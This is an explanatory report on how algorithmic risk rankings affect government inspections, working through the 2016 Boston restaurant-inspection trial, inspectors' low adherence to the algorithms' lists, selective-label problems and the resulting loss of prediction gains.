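# Why inspectors may not act on algorithmic risk rankings, and what happens to the gains from better predictions

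## How risk rankings are meant to improve inspections

Government agencies send inspectors to restaurants, factories, drug plants and waste sites to check that they follow the law. Many agencies cannot visit every place as often as the rules require, so someone has to decide where to go first. Inspectors may choose from experience or follow a fixed calendar. Some agencies now also use a risk ranking, a list of places ordered by how likely or how serious a violation is, as estimated from past data.

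A ranking helps only if it changes where inspectors go, and inspectors are often free to ignore it. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues studied a 2016 trial in Boston. The algorithms picked out dirtier restaurants than inspectors did, but inspectors mostly kept to their own choices.

### Why agencies rank, and how

Agencies can fall far short of the number of inspections they are supposed to do. US law directs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to inspect each high-risk domestic food facility at least once every three years and every other one at least once every five. GAO's *Food Safety*, a January 2025 report by Congress's auditors, found that FDA had not met its inspection targets since fiscal year 2018. A few months later, HHS OIG's *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025), a report by the US health department's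 inspector general, found that FDA was still inspecting too few facilities to meet its future deadlines. Of 29 city inspection departments that Glaeser and colleagues interviewed, 76% were behind their target number of inspections.

An agency that wants to find more violations can hire more inspectors or send the ones it has to better places. Economists usually expect diminishing returns from hiring because the agency has already inspected the worst cases, so each extra inspection finds less than the one before. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, point out that this reasoning assumes the agency ranked its cases correctly. They argue that officials regularly get the order wrong. If so, the agency can find more violations with the same staff by reordering its visits, and once it has paid for the software, it can rerun the ranking at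 little cost.

The simplest way to rank restaurants by risk is to sort them by their average violations in past inspections. A more elaborate method fits a statistical model to data from those inspections. The data include what was on file before each visit (earlier violations, the type of business, perhaps customer reviews) and what the inspector then found. The model estimates how the information on file relates to the findings, and the analyst uses that relationship to predict the result of a future visit.

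Some rankings draw on expert judgement as well as data. *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (FDA, 2018) describes the model FDA uses to score drug factories. The score combines factors such as the site's compliance history, the time since its last inspection, recalls, the number of patients exposed and the inherent risk of the product. Some of these factors are based on evidence that FDA has collected and others on the judgement of its experts.

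An agency must also decide what to predict. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, distinguish workplaces expected to have the most injuries from those where an inspection would prevent the most. These can differ because an inspection may do little to reduce some dangers. Boston's restaurant rankings were designed to predict a simpler outcome, the violations an inspector would find.

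### Advisory and binding rankings

An inspector who receives an advisory ranking keeps decision authority, the final say over where to inspect. If the ranking is binding, the agency turns it into a schedule for the inspector to carry out. Glaeser and colleagues call the first a decision aid and the second a decision rule, and observe that most organisations use algorithms as decision aids.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, runs a programme whose lists are close to binding on its local offices. Under *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), the agency draws up the lists mainly from injury records that employers submit. It sets one cut-off injury rate for manufacturers and another for other industries, and adds workplaces whose rates have been high and rising. Each local office then uses software to draw a random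 batch of 5 to 50 workplaces from its list. The office may visit them in whatever order suits its staff, but it must finish any batch it starts and document every workplace it removes or postpones.

FDA handles drug factories similarly. Headquarters staff run the model and assign the higher-risk sites to the inspection office. That office can ask to remove a site, for instance because it has gone out of business, but headquarters investigates the reason before agreeing. Both agencies therefore allow some exceptions but require officials to justify them, whereas an inspector with an advisory list can usually go somewhere else without explaining why.

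Agencies have a reason to let inspectors decide whether to follow a risk ranking. Inspectors may have private information, meaning knowledge about a case that the algorithm's data do not contain, and they may catch a recommendation that is plainly wrong. Whether this discretion does more good than harm depends on how inspectors use it.

### Prediction gain and decision gain

Suppose a city's inspectors can make 100 visits in a month. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Left to themselves, they choose restaurants where they find 7 violations on average. An algorithm produces a list of 100 other restaurants, and these average 12. What the city gets per visit depends on how the inspectors divide their time between the two lists:

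**average yield = Σ (share of visits drawn from a list × average violations found on those visits)**

The sum runs over all the lists, and the shares add up to 1. If 30 of the 100 visits come from the algorithm's list, the average yield is

0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 12 = 4.9 + 3.6 = 8.5.

The prediction gain is the extra violations that inspectors would find if they visited the algorithm's targets instead of their own. Here it is 12 − 7 = 5 per visit, or 500 over the month. The decision gain is the extra violations they actually find when they can see the ranking but still choose where to go. This is 8.5 − 7 = 1.5 per visit, or 150 over the month, which is 30% of the prediction gain.

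That figure always equals the share of visits taken from the algorithm's list when there are two lists, provided that the restaurants inspectors visit are typical of the list they come from. The gain from a better algorithm therefore depends on how often inspectors use its list, and there is no gain if they never do. If 30% of visits come from the algorithm's list, improving that list's average from 12 to 13 raises the yield by 0.3. Keeping the algorithm's original list but increasing its share of visits from 30% to 40% raises the yield by 0.5.

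If a restaurant appears on both lists, the analyst should treat the overlap as a third list with its own share and average. The share of visits also differs from adherence, which is the share of recommended inspections that inspectors carry out. If the algorithm's list had held only 40 restaurants, 30 visits would have meant 75% adherence, but they would still have been 30% of the month's visits.

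### When an override raises the yield

Real inspectors would often add their own knowledge to the algorithm's list, which the discussion so far has left out. HHS OIG found that FDA had attempted to inspect thousands of food facilities that were not in operation. Someone who works in the area might know that a facility is not operating before the database is updated.

Say that 20 of the 100 restaurants on the algorithm's list have new owners, who have refitted their kitchens since the last inspection. These 20 now average only 2 violations, the other 80 average 14.5, and the whole list still averages 12. Nothing in the city's data separates the two groups, but one inspector has seen the building work. If she follows the list to the letter, she finds 12 violations per visit. If she skips the refitted kitchens and spends those 20 visits on her usual choices, she finds

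0.8 × 14.5 + 0.2 × 7 = 11.6 + 1.4 = 13.

Her override, a choice that departs from the algorithm's recommendation, finds one more violation per visit than full adherence would. If a colleague also skips 20 restaurants, but on a hunch unrelated to the state of their kitchens, he replaces restaurants that average 12 violations with ones that average 7. His yield is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 7 = 11 violations per visit. Adherence is 80% in both cases, so a supervisor who looked only at adherence could not tell the good overrides from the bad.

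An override raises the yield when the restaurant the inspector drops would have produced fewer violations than the one that replaces it. If only 12 of the 20 restaurants she skips have been refitted and the other 8 are ordinary members of the list, the 20 average 7 violations, the same as their replacements. She therefore has to be right about 12 of the 20 just to match an inspector who follows the list.

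People see things that databases don't record. Ludwig and colleagues mention doctors who examine a patient in person and judges who listen to arguments in court. They also warn that the extra information can distract, so an official with an algorithm's advice might make worse decisions than before. They consider it an open question when the extra information helps.

The yield formula also counts only violations. An inspector might pass over a recommended restaurant because it is across town, or because another is long overdue for a visit. Glaeser and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can be better for the organisation even though it finds fewer violations. If inspectors are choosing for these reasons, travel or the number of overdue visits should fall, which can be checked.

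### The selective labels problem

The invented example included the true number of violations at every restaurant, but a real agency learns the result only where someone inspected. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A "label" is a recorded outcome that an algorithm learns from, and the labels are selective because people's earlier choices determined which outcomes anyone observed.

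In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes a gap in the data from his work for a small-loans company. Repayment records showed who was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, but there were no records when the officer had refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved, because no loan was made. Inspection data similarly lack results for places that the algorithm would have chosen but nobody visited.

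These blanks make an algorithm hard to evaluate. Suppose an analyst tests the restaurant algorithm against last month's records, before the city adopts it. Inspectors happened to visit 30 of the 100 restaurants on its list and found an average of 12 violations, but there are no records for the other 70. If a restaurant can have anywhere from 0 to 20 violations, the average for the whole list could be as low as 3.6 (if the other 70 have none) or as high as 17.6 (if they all have 20). The inspectors' own average of 7 falls within that range, so the analyst can't tell from the records which method is better.

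Inspectors may have chosen the 30 places they visited because they had noticed something, such as a smell or a blocked drain, that never reached the database. The other 70 would then be cleaner than their records suggest, and an analyst who assumed they resembled the 30 would overrate the algorithm. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes this combination of missing outcomes and private information mathematically, and in general obtains only a partial answer. A single figure requires further assumptions. One is that, among places with the same records, those inspected do not differ systematically from those not inspected. This rules out the private knowledge for which agencies value their inspectors. Another assumption, called overlap, is that every kind of place had some chance of being inspected and some chance of being left alone.

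Inspectors' performance is also hard to evaluate, because the files record only what they found. An inspector can have a high hit rate (the share of inspections that find a violation of the kind sought) and still not have visited places with worse violations. D'Amour points out that an analyst can rerun an algorithm on old cases but cannot have an official decide the same case again without its help. Ludwig and colleagues note that past data also cannot show whether people will comply with a new decision aid, which an agency learns only after putting it to use.

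Randomisation partly solves the problem of missing outcomes. D'Amour explains a method in which officials receive the algorithm's advice in some randomly chosen cases and work without it in others. An agency can then calculate the exact difference in accuracy between advised and unadvised officials, but it can still only find a range for the difference between officials and the algorithm acting alone. Agencies can also randomise the visits themselves. Johnson and colleagues could compare targeting rules for workplace inspections because OSHA had allocated some inspections at random.

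The problem affects building a ranking as well as evaluating it, because a place that nobody has inspected has no inspection history to learn from. FDA deals with this by assigning drug factories that have never had a routine inspection to be inspected regardless of their risk score. OSHA uses injury reports from employers, so it has outcome data even for workplaces it has never inspected. This makes it depend on employers to report accurately, so it also inspects a random sample of workplaces with low reported injury rates to check the data.

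### Formal and real authority

So far, decision authority has meant the right to choose. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes this right, which it calls formal authority, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In this theory, real authority depends on who has the information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but one who knows little about the matter will approve what the subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse.

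In their model a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is best. Let E be the probability that the superior succeeds, e the probability that the subordinate does, and B the superior's payoff from the project she likes best. The subordinate's favourite brings her αB on average, where α, at most 1, measures how well their interests agree. When the superior has formal authority, her expected payoff before the cost of gathering information is

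**E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.**

The superior is informed with probability E, in which case she chooses the option she prefers and gets B. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, if he has one. He has one with probability e, and it gives her αB on average. If e is 0.8, α is 0.75 and she is informed half the time, she gets 0.8B on average and accepts his proposal unexamined in 40% of cases. If she has so much to supervise that E falls to 0.1, she gets 0.64B and accepts his proposal in 72% of cases, though she has the same right to overrule him.

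An inspector with an advisory list has formal authority to choose the next visit, and she keeps real authority too if she sets the list aside. If she has no view of her own and works down the page, real authority passes to whoever designed the ranking. Under a binding schedule, the agency holds formal authority, but the inspector remains in control if a supervisor approves every request to drop a site without looking into it. FDA's investigation of removal requests keeps headquarters informed enough to refuse them. A ranking can have a similar effect even when it is only advisory, because it gives supervisors information about each neighbourhood that they may previously have had to rely on the inspector for.

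In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate has less incentive to gather information when his superior can overrule him. By the same reasoning, an inspector who may never depart from the schedule has less reason to find out which kitchens have new owners. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) later examined the allocation of authority between people and algorithms in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*.

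## The Boston trial: whether the algorithms predicted better

Boston's Inspectional Services Department enforces the Massachusetts food-safety rules in the city's restaurants. At the time of the trial, it employed 20 to 30 inspectors and assigned each to one or more of 22 wards. It moved them to new wards every two years, which gave them time to learn about the restaurants but limited the risk that they would go easy on owners they knew. Inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year, but they reached only 40% of them. Harvard SEAS's *Crunching data for a cause*, a university news article from shortly before the trial, reports 3,043 restaurants for 18 inspectors, or about 170 each.

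Inspectors decided for themselves where to go first. The head inspector mainly wanted to catch the restaurants that most endangered public health. The department also encouraged inspectors to group nearby visits, but treated this as secondary. Inspectors had their own reason to start with the dirtiest places, because a public complaint obliged them to make an extra visit within a set time.

The department measures how dirty a restaurant is in weighted violations, the sum of the points for each violation found. Level I violations, such as building defects or standing water, count for 1 point each. Level II violations, such as fruit flies, are more likely to contaminate food and count for 2. Level III violations are risk factors for food-borne illness, such as poor refrigeration, and count for 5. Between 2007 and mid-2015, scores ranged from 0 to 60.

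Several papers report the trial, and their numbers differ. The first is *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019). A longer draft, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, followed in 2022. Glaeser and colleagues published the final article under the same title in *Strategic Management Journal*, online in December 2023 and in a 2024 issue.

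### Where the algorithms came from

The data-rich algorithm came from a public tournament in 2015. DrivenData, a company that hosts prediction contests, ran it with the city, Harvard researchers and Yelp, the website where customers review restaurants. In its launch notice, *Help cities keep it fresh*, DrivenData asked entrants to find the words, phrases and ratings in Yelp reviews that predict health violations.

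*Crowdsourcing City Government* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than 700 people signed up for the competition. Entrants received 34,879 inspection records going back to 2006, along with Yelp reviews, ratings and business details for Boston restaurants over the same years. Fifty-five people submitted predictions, and 23 entered final algorithms. Yelp paid $3,000 to the winner and $1,000 each to the next two.

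The organisers tested the final algorithms on 364 inspections that the city made in the six weeks after entries closed, so no entrant could have seen the answers. They scored each algorithm by its typical error on a logarithmic scale:

**score = √( average of [log(Ŷ + 1) − log(Y + 1)]² )**

Here Ŷ is the predicted number of weighted violations at a restaurant, Y is the number the inspector found, and a lower score is better. Because of the logarithms, the score depends on the ratio between the two numbers after 1 is added to each. Predicting 11 violations when there are 5 is therefore as large an error as predicting 47 when there are 23, since both ratios are 2.

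This score measures accuracy at clean and dirty restaurants alike, but a department short of inspectors mostly needs a ranking that puts the dirtiest restaurants first. Glaeser and colleagues also estimated what the city would have found if it had inspected each algorithm's top 364 restaurants. The actual inspections found 3,604 weighted violations, about 10 per visit. The estimate was 5,406 for the winning algorithm, or 50% more, and 4,756 for the runner-up, or 32% more. These were forecasts because inspectors had not visited every restaurant the algorithms would have chosen. The 2016 trial was meant to test the gain in practice.

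Boston used the runner-up in the trial because the city thought it would be much easier to run in-house than the winner. The 2019 and 2022 versions put the runner-up's theoretical gain at about 40%, higher than the original 32%. Qingchen Wang, a doctoral student, designed the algorithm. According to DrivenData's *Announcing the results of our Keeping It Fresh competition*, Wang noticed that many restaurants do not clean up after failing an inspection, and he adjusted his predictions for these repeat offenders.

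Wang's algorithm is a random forest, which is made of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts past inspections into groups using a series of questions, such as whether the restaurant had more than five violations last time. It then predicts a new restaurant's result by taking the average for the group that restaurant falls into. A single tree's predictions can easily reflect chance patterns rather than real ones, so a random forest grows each tree on a random sample of the data and averages their predictions. Boston's had 1,001 trees.

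The trees could use the number and type of past violations, the inspectors' notes, the time since the last visit, and the number of businesses and inspections nearby. Yelp provided the text of every review, star ratings, counts of words such as "unclean", facts about the reviewers, and business details such as price range and noise level. City data scientists adapted the model and reran it before the trial.

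The data-poor algorithm sorts each ward's restaurants by their average past violations. A restaurant whose violations fell from 16 to 10 to 4 has the same average, 10, as one whose violations rose from 4 to 10 to 16. The random forest has more detail about each inspection and could in principle distinguish the two. But the average needs no outside data, and anyone with a spreadsheet can calculate it.

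### How the trial worked

The trial ran from 1 February to 25 March 2016, in four periods of about two weeks. Before each period, the head inspector asked all the inspectors to rank the restaurants in their wards in the order they intended to visit them. The city's data team used the two algorithms to rank each ward's restaurants.

The team combined these rankings into a docket, the list of restaurants that an inspector received for the period. In Glaeser and colleagues' 2022 version, inspectors typically ranked 15 to 21 restaurants. If an inspector ranked 18, the team added the top 18 from each algorithm, which made 54 names. It then deleted any duplicates, shuffled the list and gave it to the inspector. (The 2019 version describes a fixed 15 names from each method.) The trial left out hospitals, nursing homes, repeat inspections and restaurants that someone had complained about, because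 inspectors had to visit these anyway.

The department presented the docket as a "new way of doing inspections" and asked inspectors to work down it from the top. It told them that the data team had added restaurants to the inspectors' own choices, using data to find places more likely to have violations. It did not mention that an algorithm had picked these restaurants. The aim was to avoid algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is more accurate than people. This reluctance is strongest after someone has seen the algorithm make a mistake.

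Inspectors submitted their rankings before they saw the docket, so the researchers knew where each inspector would have gone without it. The docket mixed the three methods' choices in random order, so an inspector who followed it and stopped halfway would have visited a fair sample of all three. If the inspectors' own choices had come first, inspectors who ran out of time would never have reached the algorithms' choices.

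The trial also sent the same inspectors to both kinds of restaurant within the same two months, so a general change in the city's standards could not explain a difference between them. But the trial was not blind, because inspectors who remembered their own lists could recognise the names the data team had added. This might have affected how closely they looked.

### What the inspections found

Inspectors visited 361 restaurants during the trial. For their main comparison in the 2022 version, Glaeser and colleagues kept the 280 that at least one method had ranked in its top 20. Inspectors had ranked only their leading choices, so this compared like with like. The researchers fitted the following regression:

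**violations = α + β·rich + γ·poor + δ·multiple + error**

The variable "rich" is 1 for a restaurant that only the data-rich algorithm had ranked in its top 20, and 0 for any other. "Poor" does the same for the data-poor algorithm, and "multiple" marks restaurants that two or three methods had ranked in their top 20. For restaurants that only the inspectors had chosen, all three variables are 0, so α is the average number of weighted violations at those restaurants. The other coefficients are the differences between that average and the averages of the other groups. The 2022 results were:

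| Method that ranked the restaurant in its top 20 | Restaurants inspected | Average weighted violations | Difference from inspectors' choices (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 171 | 6.80 | – |
| Data-rich algorithm only | 29 | 11.83 | 5.03 (1.24) |
| Data-poor algorithm only | 28 | 11.68 | 4.88 (1.62) |
| More than one method | 52 | 14.46 | 7.66 (1.31) |

Inspectors found about five more violation points per visit at restaurants chosen only by one algorithm than at restaurants chosen only by inspectors, equivalent to one more Level III violation. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 2.6 to 7.5 points for the data-rich algorithm and 1.7 to 8.1 for the data-poor one. Both gains are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is uncertain.

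The dirtiest restaurants were those that more than one method had ranked highly. In a second regression, restaurants that both algorithms, but not the inspectors, had ranked highly averaged 14.9 weighted violations, and those that all three methods had ranked highly averaged 15.8.

In the 2019 version, the researchers used a different comparison, counting a restaurant once for each method that ranked it in the top 20, so 245 restaurants produced 372 observations. Restaurants on the inspectors' lists averaged 8.19 weighted violations. Those on the data-rich algorithm's lists averaged 4.51 more (a gain of 55%), and those on the data-poor algorithm's lists averaged 4.02 more (49%). The corresponding gains in the 2022 version are 74% and 72%.

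The starting point in 2019 is probably higher partly because it includes restaurants that appear on more than one list. These restaurants are dirtier than average, and the 2022 regression puts them in a separate group, which makes the inspectors' list look cleaner. The 2019 method comes closer to measuring the prediction gain a city would get by switching to an algorithm, because inspectors would then visit the algorithm's whole list, including restaurants they would have chosen anyway. The 2022 method shows what the algorithms found at restaurants the inspectors hadn't chosen.

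The final article by Glaeser and colleagues also reports that both algorithms produced substantial prediction gains and that most of the benefit came from using data at all. It includes interviews with 55 other inspection departments, up from 29 in the 2022 draft.

### The near-tie between the two algorithms

The data-rich algorithm beat the simple average by only 0.15 weighted violations per visit in the 2022 version, but the trial was too small to show whether the reviews and the 1,001 trees helped. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.76 to 4.06, which is compatible with the data-rich algorithm finding about four more weighted violations per visit than the average, or nearly four fewer. Four violations is most of the gain that either algorithm made over the inspectors.

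The interval is wide because the comparison uses only 57 restaurants, 29 from one algorithm and 28 from the other. Restaurants that both algorithms chose don't help show which one predicted better. Because the width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the city would have needed about 15 times as many restaurants, or some 870, to narrow this one to plus or minus one violation, if their results varied as much.

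Even a precise tie would have been hard to interpret, because the data-rich algorithm differs from the other in having Yelp data, a fuller inspection history and a more flexible model. If the reviews improved its predictions and the more flexible model made them worse, the two effects could cancel out.

Seattle provides better evidence on reviews. The Boston tournament built on an earlier Seattle study, which reported that the words in Yelp reviews predicted a restaurant's hygiene better than its inspection history did. Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, reran that study and found that its result depended on which inspections it included. It used only 612 of about 13,000 inspections, half with very bad scores and half with perfect ones. The perfect scores came disproportionately from the same few restaurants, so the model could learn to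 recognise a restaurant's name instead of signs of good hygiene.

When Altenburger and Ho drew the clean restaurants at random, the accuracy of predictions from review words fell from 83% to 69%, slightly below the 71% for inspection history. They then used random forests again to predict the full score, this time with nearly all the routine inspections. Reviews did not significantly improve the predictions once the model had the inspection history and basic facts about the restaurant. Seattle's scoring system and data differ from Boston's, but this result, based on 12,613 inspections, makes a small benefit from reviews more plausible than the Boston trial could on its own.

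### How far to trust the prediction gain

The inspectors may not have been trying to predict violations, which casts some doubt on the prediction gain. According to the 2022 version, the head inspector asked for the order in which they intended to inspect restaurants, and an inspector might have answered with a convenient route. In the 2019 version, he asked for the order in which they felt restaurants should be inspected, which is closer to a judgement of risk. Glaeser and colleagues assume that the rankings reflect risk because the department had told inspectors to put risk first. If that is wrong, the trial is weaker evidence of how well inspectors can spot a dirty restaurant. It still compares the algorithms with the visits inspectors had planned, which is the comparison a city needs when deciding whether to change its system.

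The dockets also changed partway through the trial because inspectors could not finish them. For the last two periods, the city filled them with leftover restaurants from earlier dockets, up to a maximum of 47, so the three methods no longer necessarily contributed equal numbers. In the 2019 version, leftovers went onto the docket first in every period after the opening one. When the researchers used only the first two periods, the gains were 4.39 for the data-rich algorithm and 4.23 for the data-poor one, slightly smaller than in the full trial. They also tried cut-offs other than the top 20, and with all 361 inspected restaurants the gains were 4.28 and 4.13.

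A more serious problem is that inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the dockets, which raises the selective labels problem again. Inspectors skipped the algorithms' choices more often than their own. If the algorithms' choices they did visit were mainly restaurants they already suspected were dirty, the trial would overstate the prediction gain.

By a rough calculation, this effect would have to be very strong to erase the prediction gain. In the 2022 version, 205 restaurants were in the top 20 of one algorithm and no other method. Inspectors visited 57 of them and found an average of 11.8 weighted violations. The restaurants they visited from their own lists averaged 6.8. If the ones they skipped on those lists had the same average, the gain would vanish only if the 148 unvisited algorithm choices averaged about 4.9, less than half the average for the 57 that inspectors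 visited. Inspectors would have had to be very good at picking out the dirty restaurants among the algorithms' choices, even though their own choices were fairly clean. That seems unlikely, but a smaller effect of the same kind could have inflated the gain.

Glaeser and colleagues checked whether inspectors had visited only the top of the algorithms' lists, which would have favoured the algorithms in the comparison. In the 2022 version, the restaurants inspectors visited had an average rank of 10.4 on the inspectors' own lists and 11.7 on the data-rich list, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the 2019 version, however, visited restaurants ranked 1.5 places higher on the data-poor list than on the inspectors' own. Neither gap matters much, because the number of violations hardly varied with rank. The check would miss selection that doesn't show up in the rankings, such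 as an inspector choosing a restaurant because of something she had seen through the window. The researchers accept that the unvisited restaurants could be much cleaner, which would make the true gain smaller.

The city's later figures also suggest a gain, but they are weaker evidence. The City of Boston's *2016 Year in Review* (2017) states that inspectors had been using a predictive model since June 2016, and that the number of inspections finding critical violations had risen by 20–25%. DrivenData's *Using Yelp reviews to flag restaurant health risks* reports 25% more violations. Neither describes a comparison group, so stricter inspectors or dirtier restaurants could explain some of the rise. The city's model also differed from both algorithms in the trial because it used complaints and other municipal data.

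## The Boston trial: what inspectors did with the lists

The dockets listed 1,042 restaurants across the four periods, far more than inspectors could visit, and inspectors reached 361 of them, or 35%. Each inspector made about 20 of these visits over the trial, or five in each two-week period, on top of the complaint and repeat inspections that the trial left out. An inspector who worked down a docket's shuffled names in order would still have visited roughly the same share of each method's choices.

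### How often inspectors followed each list

The shares were very different. In their 2022 version, Glaeser and colleagues counted 674 restaurants that at least one method had ranked in its top 20. Inspectors visited 280 of these, or 42%. The last column of the table shows how many visits each group would have received if inspectors had visited 42% of every group.

| Method that ranked the restaurant in its top 20 | Restaurants listed | Restaurants visited | Share visited | Visits at an equal share |
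|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 171 | 58% | 122 |
| Data-rich algorithm only | 108 | 29 | 27% | 45 |
| Data-poor algorithm only | 97 | 28 | 29% | 40 |
| More than one method | 176 | 52 | 30% | 73 |

Inspectors were about twice as likely to visit a restaurant that only they had chosen as one that only an algorithm had chosen. The gap is much too large to be due to chance. If the visits had been shared equally, about 49 of the 280 would have gone to restaurants that an algorithm had ranked highly instead of to the inspectors' own choices. The city put skipped restaurants back on later dockets, so inspectors had more than one chance to visit many of them.

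In the 2019 version, Glaeser and colleagues instead counted a restaurant on every list that included it, and found similar rates. Adherence was 61% for the inspectors' own lists, 31% for the data-rich algorithm's and 32% for the data-poor algorithm's.

Restaurants on more than one list had the most violations, yet inspectors visited only 30% of them. Some of these restaurants were on the inspectors' own lists, and others had been picked only by the two algorithms. Of the 52 that inspectors visited, 31 were on their own lists and 21 were not. The 2022 version does not give this split for the 124 they didn't visit, but it reports that most of the overlap was between the algorithms. If inspectors visited 58% of their own choices whether or not an algorithm agreed, about 53 of the 176 restaurants were their own choices, and they visited just 21 of the other 123, or 17%. On that assumption, adherence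 was lowest for the restaurants that both algorithms had picked, which averaged nearly 15 weighted violations.

Inspectors may not have known that these restaurants stood out. A restaurant that both algorithms had ranked near the top appeared on the docket only once, in a random position, like any other. An inspector could recognise her own choices, but she could not tell which of the other restaurants both algorithms had ranked highly.

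### Differences between inspectors

Glaeser and colleagues found little difference in adherence from one inspector to the next, so a few stubborn inspectors don't explain why it was low. Nearly all inspectors visited more of their own choices than of the algorithms'. But even an inspector who followed the docket exactly would probably have done so, because restaurants that only inspectors had chosen made up 43% of the 674, against 30% for those that only one algorithm had chosen. Better evidence that inspectors favored their own choices is that restaurants only they had chosen received 61% of actual visits, compared with their 43% share of the 674.

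The trial was too small to detect modest differences between inspectors. Each inspector made about 16 of the 280 visits, so a share of 61% has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. Still, the inspectors generally leaned towards their own choices, which suggests a cause common to most of them, such as their working habits or the way the department had set up the dockets.

Inspectors elsewhere have differed more in their use of algorithmic recommendations. Another department that Glaeser and colleagues interviewed offered them to its 36 inspectors, and 39% never used them. Inspectors with three to nine years in the department were the most likely to use them (12 of 15), compared with 4 of 7 with under three years and 5 of 10 with over twelve. Only four inspectors looked at the recommendations every week. These figures measure whether inspectors consulted a tool at all, whereas in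 Boston everyone received the docket and the trial measured which of the listed restaurants they visited.

### What the choices cost

Glaeser and colleagues did not estimate how many violations the city missed because of these choices, but their tables contain enough for a rough calculation. It takes each group's average weighted violations from the trial's main comparison, with the groups in the same order as in the table above. The actual visits produced an average of

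(171 × 6.80 + 29 × 11.83 + 28 × 11.68 + 52 × 14.46) ÷ 280 = 9.2.

If inspectors had instead spread the same number of visits evenly over the 674 restaurants, the average would have been

(293 × 6.80 + 108 × 11.83 + 97 × 11.68 + 176 × 14.46) ÷ 674 = 10.3.

This is roughly what they would have found by working down the dockets in order. If they had gone only to the 381 restaurants that at least one algorithm had ranked in its top 20, the average would have been

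(108 × 11.83 + 97 × 11.68 + 176 × 14.46) ÷ 381 = 13.0.

Both hypothetical figures assume that the restaurants inspectors skipped were as dirty, on average, as the ones they visited in the same group.

On that assumption, inspectors found 1.1 fewer weighted violations per visit than they would have by following the dockets, or about 300 fewer over the 280 visits. They found 3.8 fewer per visit, or nearly 1,060 in all, than they would have by visiting only the algorithms' choices. Because the group averages come from small samples, sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.8 to 1.4 for the first per-visit figure and about 2.7 to 4.8 for the second.

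Less than a third of the larger shortfall came from inspectors departing from the dockets. The rest came from the dockets themselves, which included every restaurant that inspectors had prioritised as well as the algorithms' choices. The city wanted both included, and comparing the methods required it. As a result, even an inspector who followed her docket perfectly would have spent more than 40% of her visits on restaurants that neither algorithm had ranked highly. To get the full prediction gain, an agency would have to change what goes on the list as well as how closely inspectors follow it.

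### Whether the skipped restaurants were cleaner

The calculation would overstate the loss if inspectors had visited the dirtiest of the algorithms' choices and skipped the cleaner ones. It assumes that the 272 restaurants they skipped from an algorithm's top 20 averaged 13.0 weighted violations. A fairly small error in that figure would remove the smaller loss. If the average was actually 10.3, inspectors lost nothing by departing from the dockets. If inspectors also chose the dirtier restaurants on their own lists, the skipped restaurants in each group would need to have had only 1.8 fewer violations than the visited ones. The larger loss is harder to account for this way, because the 272 would have to average about 7.7, slightly below the average for restaurants that inspectors visited from their own lists.

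The main evidence against such selection is the researchers' finding that the visited restaurants did not come mainly from the top of the algorithms' lists. In the 2022 version, their average position on each method's list was between 10 and 12, and a restaurant drawn at random from a list of 20 would average 10.5. Inspectors seem to have disregarded even their own rankings. Once the docket had shuffled the names, they were apparently no more likely to visit restaurants they had ranked near the top than those near the bottom.

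But violations hardly varied with rank, so an inspector with private information could choose the dirtier restaurants without this showing in the average positions. The evidence on rank and violations is also imprecise. For both algorithms, the estimated change in violations per position, relative to the inspectors' lists, was close to zero, but with a margin of error of about half a violation either way. Over ten positions, that margin grows to about five violations, as large as the gap between the algorithms' choices and the inspectors'.

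Other data in the 2022 version suggest that the visited restaurants were not a random sample. Only 16% of them accepted reservations, compared with 28% of those that inspectors skipped, and 32% offered table service, compared with 42%. Inspectors' preference for their own lists does not explain the difference in reservations, because restaurants on those lists were about as likely to accept them as restaurants on the algorithms' lists. Visited and skipped restaurants had almost identical Yelp ratings, 2.93 and 2.94. These data don't show whether the visited restaurants were dirtier than the skipped ones. The city could have found out by sending inspectors to a random sample of the skipped restaurants.

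The gap between the algorithms' choices and the inspectors' own is so large that selection of this kind is unlikely to explain all of it. It is less certain that inspectors would have found more by following the mixed dockets they were given, because that claim would be wrong if they were moderately good at spotting dirty restaurants.

### How much of the gain Boston kept

The published descriptions of the result differ on whether any of the gains from better predictions survived. The abstract of the 2022 version says the prediction gains "did not result in improved decisions". The main text repeats this claim but also says inspectors dissipated "much of" the gains, which implies that some survived. The final article repeats the stronger wording in its research summary, but in the summary for managers Glaeser and colleagues write that better predictions "do not fully translate into improved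 decisions".

The milder wording fits the numbers better. Measuring how much of the gain survived requires comparing the actual yield with what inspectors would have found from their own lists. The average of 6.80 for restaurants that only inspectors had chosen is too low for this comparison, because it leaves out the dirtier restaurants that an algorithm had also chosen. Including the 31 of those that were visited, the inspectors' lists averaged about 7.9 over 202 visits. The other 78 visits went to restaurants that only the algorithms had ranked in their top 20, and these averaged about 12.6.

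| Where the 280 visits go | Average weighted violations per visit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' own lists only | 7.9 | 2,220 |
| Actual visits | 9.2 | 2,580 |
| Spread evenly over the dockets' top-20 restaurants | 10.3 | 2,890 |
| Restaurants ranked highly by an algorithm | 13.0 | 3,640 |

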